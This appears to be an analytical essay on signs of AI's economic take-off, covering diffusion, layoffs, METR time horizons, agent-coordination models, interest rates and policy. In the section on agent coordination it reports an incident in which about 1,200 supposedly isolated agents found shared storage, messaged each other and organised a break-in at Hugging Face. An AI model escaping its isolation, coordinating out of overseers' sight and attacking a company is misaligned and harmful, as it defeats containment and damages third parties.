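| Productivity gain from AI so far | 0.3 to 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

In the extreme scenario, the amount of work people do with AI grows more than fivefold in 18 months, while in the modest one it grows by about 60 percent. A good survey should be able to detect that difference. The difference in productivity would be harder to detect, because it is about 2 percent over a year and a half, and US productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

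### The readings in 2026

Nobody measures diffusion directly. In late 2025, the 18 percent of US firms that used AI accounted for 32 percent of all employment. Korinek and colleagues put diffusion at only 10 percent because these firms use AI for only some tasks, and only some of the time. That estimate is right if the firms use AI for about a third of the work it suits. If they use it for 60 percent, diffusion is already 19 percent, nearly the modest scenario's value for 2030. The 14 percent figure is also uncertain. It is based on how people use Claude at work, leaves out tasks with little recorded use, and counts a task at half weight when AI only assists.

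People hand over the whole task in about half of uses of Claude's chat interface, and in about three quarters of uses when companies connect their own software to the model. These shares match the modest and substantial scenarios, respectively, and the extreme scenario assumes 90 percent. But they cover only one company's customers, and the overall share can rise just because more use comes through software.

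Layoff announcements have changed more visibly. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites counts in which US employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, employers blamed AI for about a fifth of announced cuts, more than any other reason. An employer may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, so the increase partly reflects what sounds good to investors. Announced cuts are also a small share of all layoffs, which total well over a million a month.

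Layoffs could exceed what AI's abilities justify. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting loss in sales. If ten equal firms sell to the same workers, each bears about a tenth of the lost sales from its own layoffs. All ten therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. A wave of layoffs would then show that firms expect to save money, but not that AI has made the economy much more productive.

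The best early evidence on jobs and pay probably comes from young workers. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), entry-level employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7 to 19 percent and starting pay by 4.2 percent, while experienced workers' jobs and pay have held steady or risen. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages as mixed and say the effects on the overall labour market have been muted so far.

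The labour share was recently at a record low of 53 percent, but it had been drifting down since long before generative AI, so the speed of its decline would be more informative than its level. From mid-2026 to 2030, it falls by about half a percentage point in total in the modest scenario and by about 4 points a year in the extreme one.

The return to capital should rise if AI makes machines scarce and valuable. The model starts from a return of 6.5 percent a year after depreciation, an estimate from earlier research rather than a current measurement. Even in the extreme scenario, the return rises only to about 8.3 percent by 2030. An increase of less than two percentage points would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a few years of unusually good profits.

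Investment has changed the most, and forecasters expect the largest US technology firms to roughly double their spending in 2026. Korinek's slides for a Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (2026), list rapid advances in capability and flows of money, chips, talent and energy into AI among the first symptoms of a take-off. Later symptoms would be fast progress in other sciences, a falling price for cognitive work and, after capable robots arrive, rapid growth. The early symptoms are clearly present, but they would also appear in an investment boom that ended in disappointment, because investors spend based on what they expect.

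Measured productivity has picked up too, though probably for reasons that predate generative AI.

### What capability tests add

AI's abilities should change before the economy does, so tests of those abilities could give earlier warning. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold each year. Public models have reached up to 27 hours, and if the trend lasted until the end of 2027, they would reach roughly 330 hours, or two months of full-time work.

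The same month, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in METR's tests. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

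These findings are compatible, because a time horizon mostly measures work with checkable answers, but their economic consequences differ. An office whose work a computer can check could soon hand most of it over to AI, while one where people have to review the results would save much less. Time horizons could therefore be long while economic growth stays modest for some time. The gap in AI performance between the two kinds of work is probably the most useful capability measure to follow, though there is no reason to assume that it will last.

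The time horizons have wide margins of error. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long a person would need for them. November's figure of 27 hours comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether her first forecast or her correction was closer.

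Research inside the AI companies may be the earliest indicator of a growth explosion, but it is the hardest for outsiders to see. METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI may be doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

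If the doubling is real, it counts against the strictest views on bottlenecks, as Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report*. The formula for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips supports this conclusion. If the laboratory spends half its budget on computing, a doubling requires an elasticity of at least 0.5 between researchers and computing power, which rules out values as low as 0.3. If it spends 70 percent, the elasticity must be at least about 0.66. Davidson adds that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later, so he treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

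### Whether AI agents can work together

Nearly all these tests examine a single AI system, whereas companies compete as organisations. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, argues that the economy will change most when AI agents become good at coordinating. That would explain why large gains in AI systems' abilities have changed the economy so little.

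Their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), separates competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, meaning how well agents work with others. In its worked example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is the firm's competence and c its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of meetings, lost information and conflicting aims, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

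m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

workers. With c at 0.78, the human average in the example, that is about 7. It is 16 or 17 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 and above there is no best size, so a larger firm always produces more per worker, and one giant AI firm can take over any market big enough to absorb its output.

A more competent firm produces more at every size, but its best size stays the same. Competence depends on the mix of people. In the example, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse scores, and two coordinators score 1 at both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which is low if either average is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a coder and a writer together have 5. Copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so adding copies never produces this gain. 新智元 describes an experiment with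 100 people in which pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs.

Next, firms in the example can rent an AI that is only as good as the average person working alone. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but wages fall by 30 percent for coders and writers and by 46 percent for coordinators, because firms can make unlimited copies of the AI, so people are less scarce. If AI then surpasses everyone at both skills but coordinates no better, the coordinators, who were the worst at every task, earn more than the coders and writers.

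People can lose their jobs gradually or all at once. If AI slowly gets better at tasks, firms that employ both people and AI shed coders and writers one by one. In another version, in which people can earn more outside these firms, AI's skills stay fixed while its coordination, c, improves. When c reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs together. That is well below the threshold of 1, so employment can collapse suddenly even if AI doesn't coordinate perfectly.

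Today's agents seem to be far from that point. According to 新智元, the output of AI teams grows with the number of agents raised to a power of 0.48 to 0.68 (c in the model), so doubling a team adds between 39 and 60 percent to its output. It puts the best team size at two to five agents. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and others in which adding agents made step-by-step planning 39 to 70 percent worse.

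In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared storage area, exchanged 70,000 messages through it, and organised a break-in by 700 agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents didn't do their assigned work, but it also shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without being asked. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how people set up the teams.

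Imas concludes that people should track coordination more closely and expect effects on wages before employment. The advice on coordination seems sound, but the claim about wages depends on the model's assumption that wages adjust at once. In the Anthropic Institute's model, wages adjust slowly and much of the damage is unemployment. Among young workers, entry-level employment has fallen by more than starting pay, which fits slow adjustment better, so it is safer to watch both wages and employment.

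### What interest rates say about investors' expectations

Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money if they misjudge the future. In a 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the argument with standard asset-pricing theory:

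real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer later would rather spend now, so borrowers have to offer them more to save. People who expect to die have little reason to save either. With impatience at 1 percent, θ at 1 and growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. Growth of 18 percent would raise it to 19 percent, and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would add 5 points to either figure. High rates therefore can't distinguish abundance from catastrophe.

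In 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds has since risen, from around 1.5 percent in early 2023 to about 2.5 percent in 2025.

The significance of a one-point rise in rates depends on how strongly rates should respond to a possibility. Suppose investors think there is some chance that a bond's repayment will be worth nothing to them, because they will be dead or too rich for it to matter. They will pay proportionally less for the bond, which raises its yield as follows.

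| Chance that the repayment will be worthless | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

AI almost certainly doesn't explain the whole rise since 2023, because governments have borrowed heavily and central banks have reduced their bond holdings. If it did, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of explosion or extinction within 30 years by about 25 percentage points. The table also shows that the test can't easily detect moderate beliefs. If investors saw a 10 percent chance of either outcome, the 30-year rate would be less than half a point higher, which is easy to miss among the other causes. Low rates are good evidence only that investors as a group don't consider such an outcome likely.

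Economists have also questioned the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly means more of today's goods, extra money will matter less later, so people have less reason to save. But if growth brings a treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life, people have a strong reason to save for it, and rates could stay low even if investors expect transformative AI.

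The part about extinction is also open to doubt, since few people respond to a possible catastrophe by borrowing and spending heavily. Many would plan for the case in which they survive, because their plans matter only then. But the theory requires only that people save somewhat less.

Korinek expects investment in AI to push interest rates up, and workers who save more because they fear for their jobs to push them down, so rates could stay flat even if both effects are large. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households competing for wealth because those that are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. In the model, this competition alone raises interest rates substantially before the AI arrives. High rates could therefore reflect competition over who will own AI as well as an expectation of faster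 growth.

There would be little doubt that a growth explosion was under way, even without bond-market data, by the time real interest rates reached the level implied by Korinek's account of an AGI economy. In that account, the real rate equals what a unit of capital produces minus its depreciation. The resulting rate is 40 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's calibration.

### Decisions that need not wait

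Governments can choose policies that would be useful in several scenarios without first identifying which one is under way. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay the DeepMind Institute published in July, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies on four criteria: effects on people's welfare and resilience, effects on their agency and democratic power, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. A policy that works well in one scenario but fails in another does worse on durability.

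A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies in situations ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated multi-agent method produced the assessments, so they are weaker evidence than policy trials would be.

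A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the state guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned, a designer earning $40,000 receives nothing. If AI cuts those earnings to $10,000, the designer receives $7,000. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the loss, and total spending rises automatically with the number of people who lose income. Funding it is harder in the severe scenarios, because revenue from wage taxes would shrink as claims increased.

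Other policies depend more on the scenario. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have studied steering technology towards uses that raise low earners' pay. Steering is worthwhile when redistribution is costly, but it becomes less effective as labour's role in the economy shrinks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend an automation tax, which would correct the excess automation in their model. If displaced workers found new jobs quickly and the excess were small, the same tax could hold back useful investment.

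Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches its proposals to the severity of the disruption. It gives priority to expanded unemployment insurance while displacement is still temporary. For unprecedented unemployment it suggests, with less certainty, basic income, public wealth funds or shared ownership of companies. A government could legislate for the insurance now and have it start automatically when unemployment among cognitive workers passes a threshold such as 4.5 percent, compared with the model's normal rate of 2.9 percent. In the modest scenario, AI alone would never trigger it. An ordinary recession might, but laid-off office workers would need the money then too.
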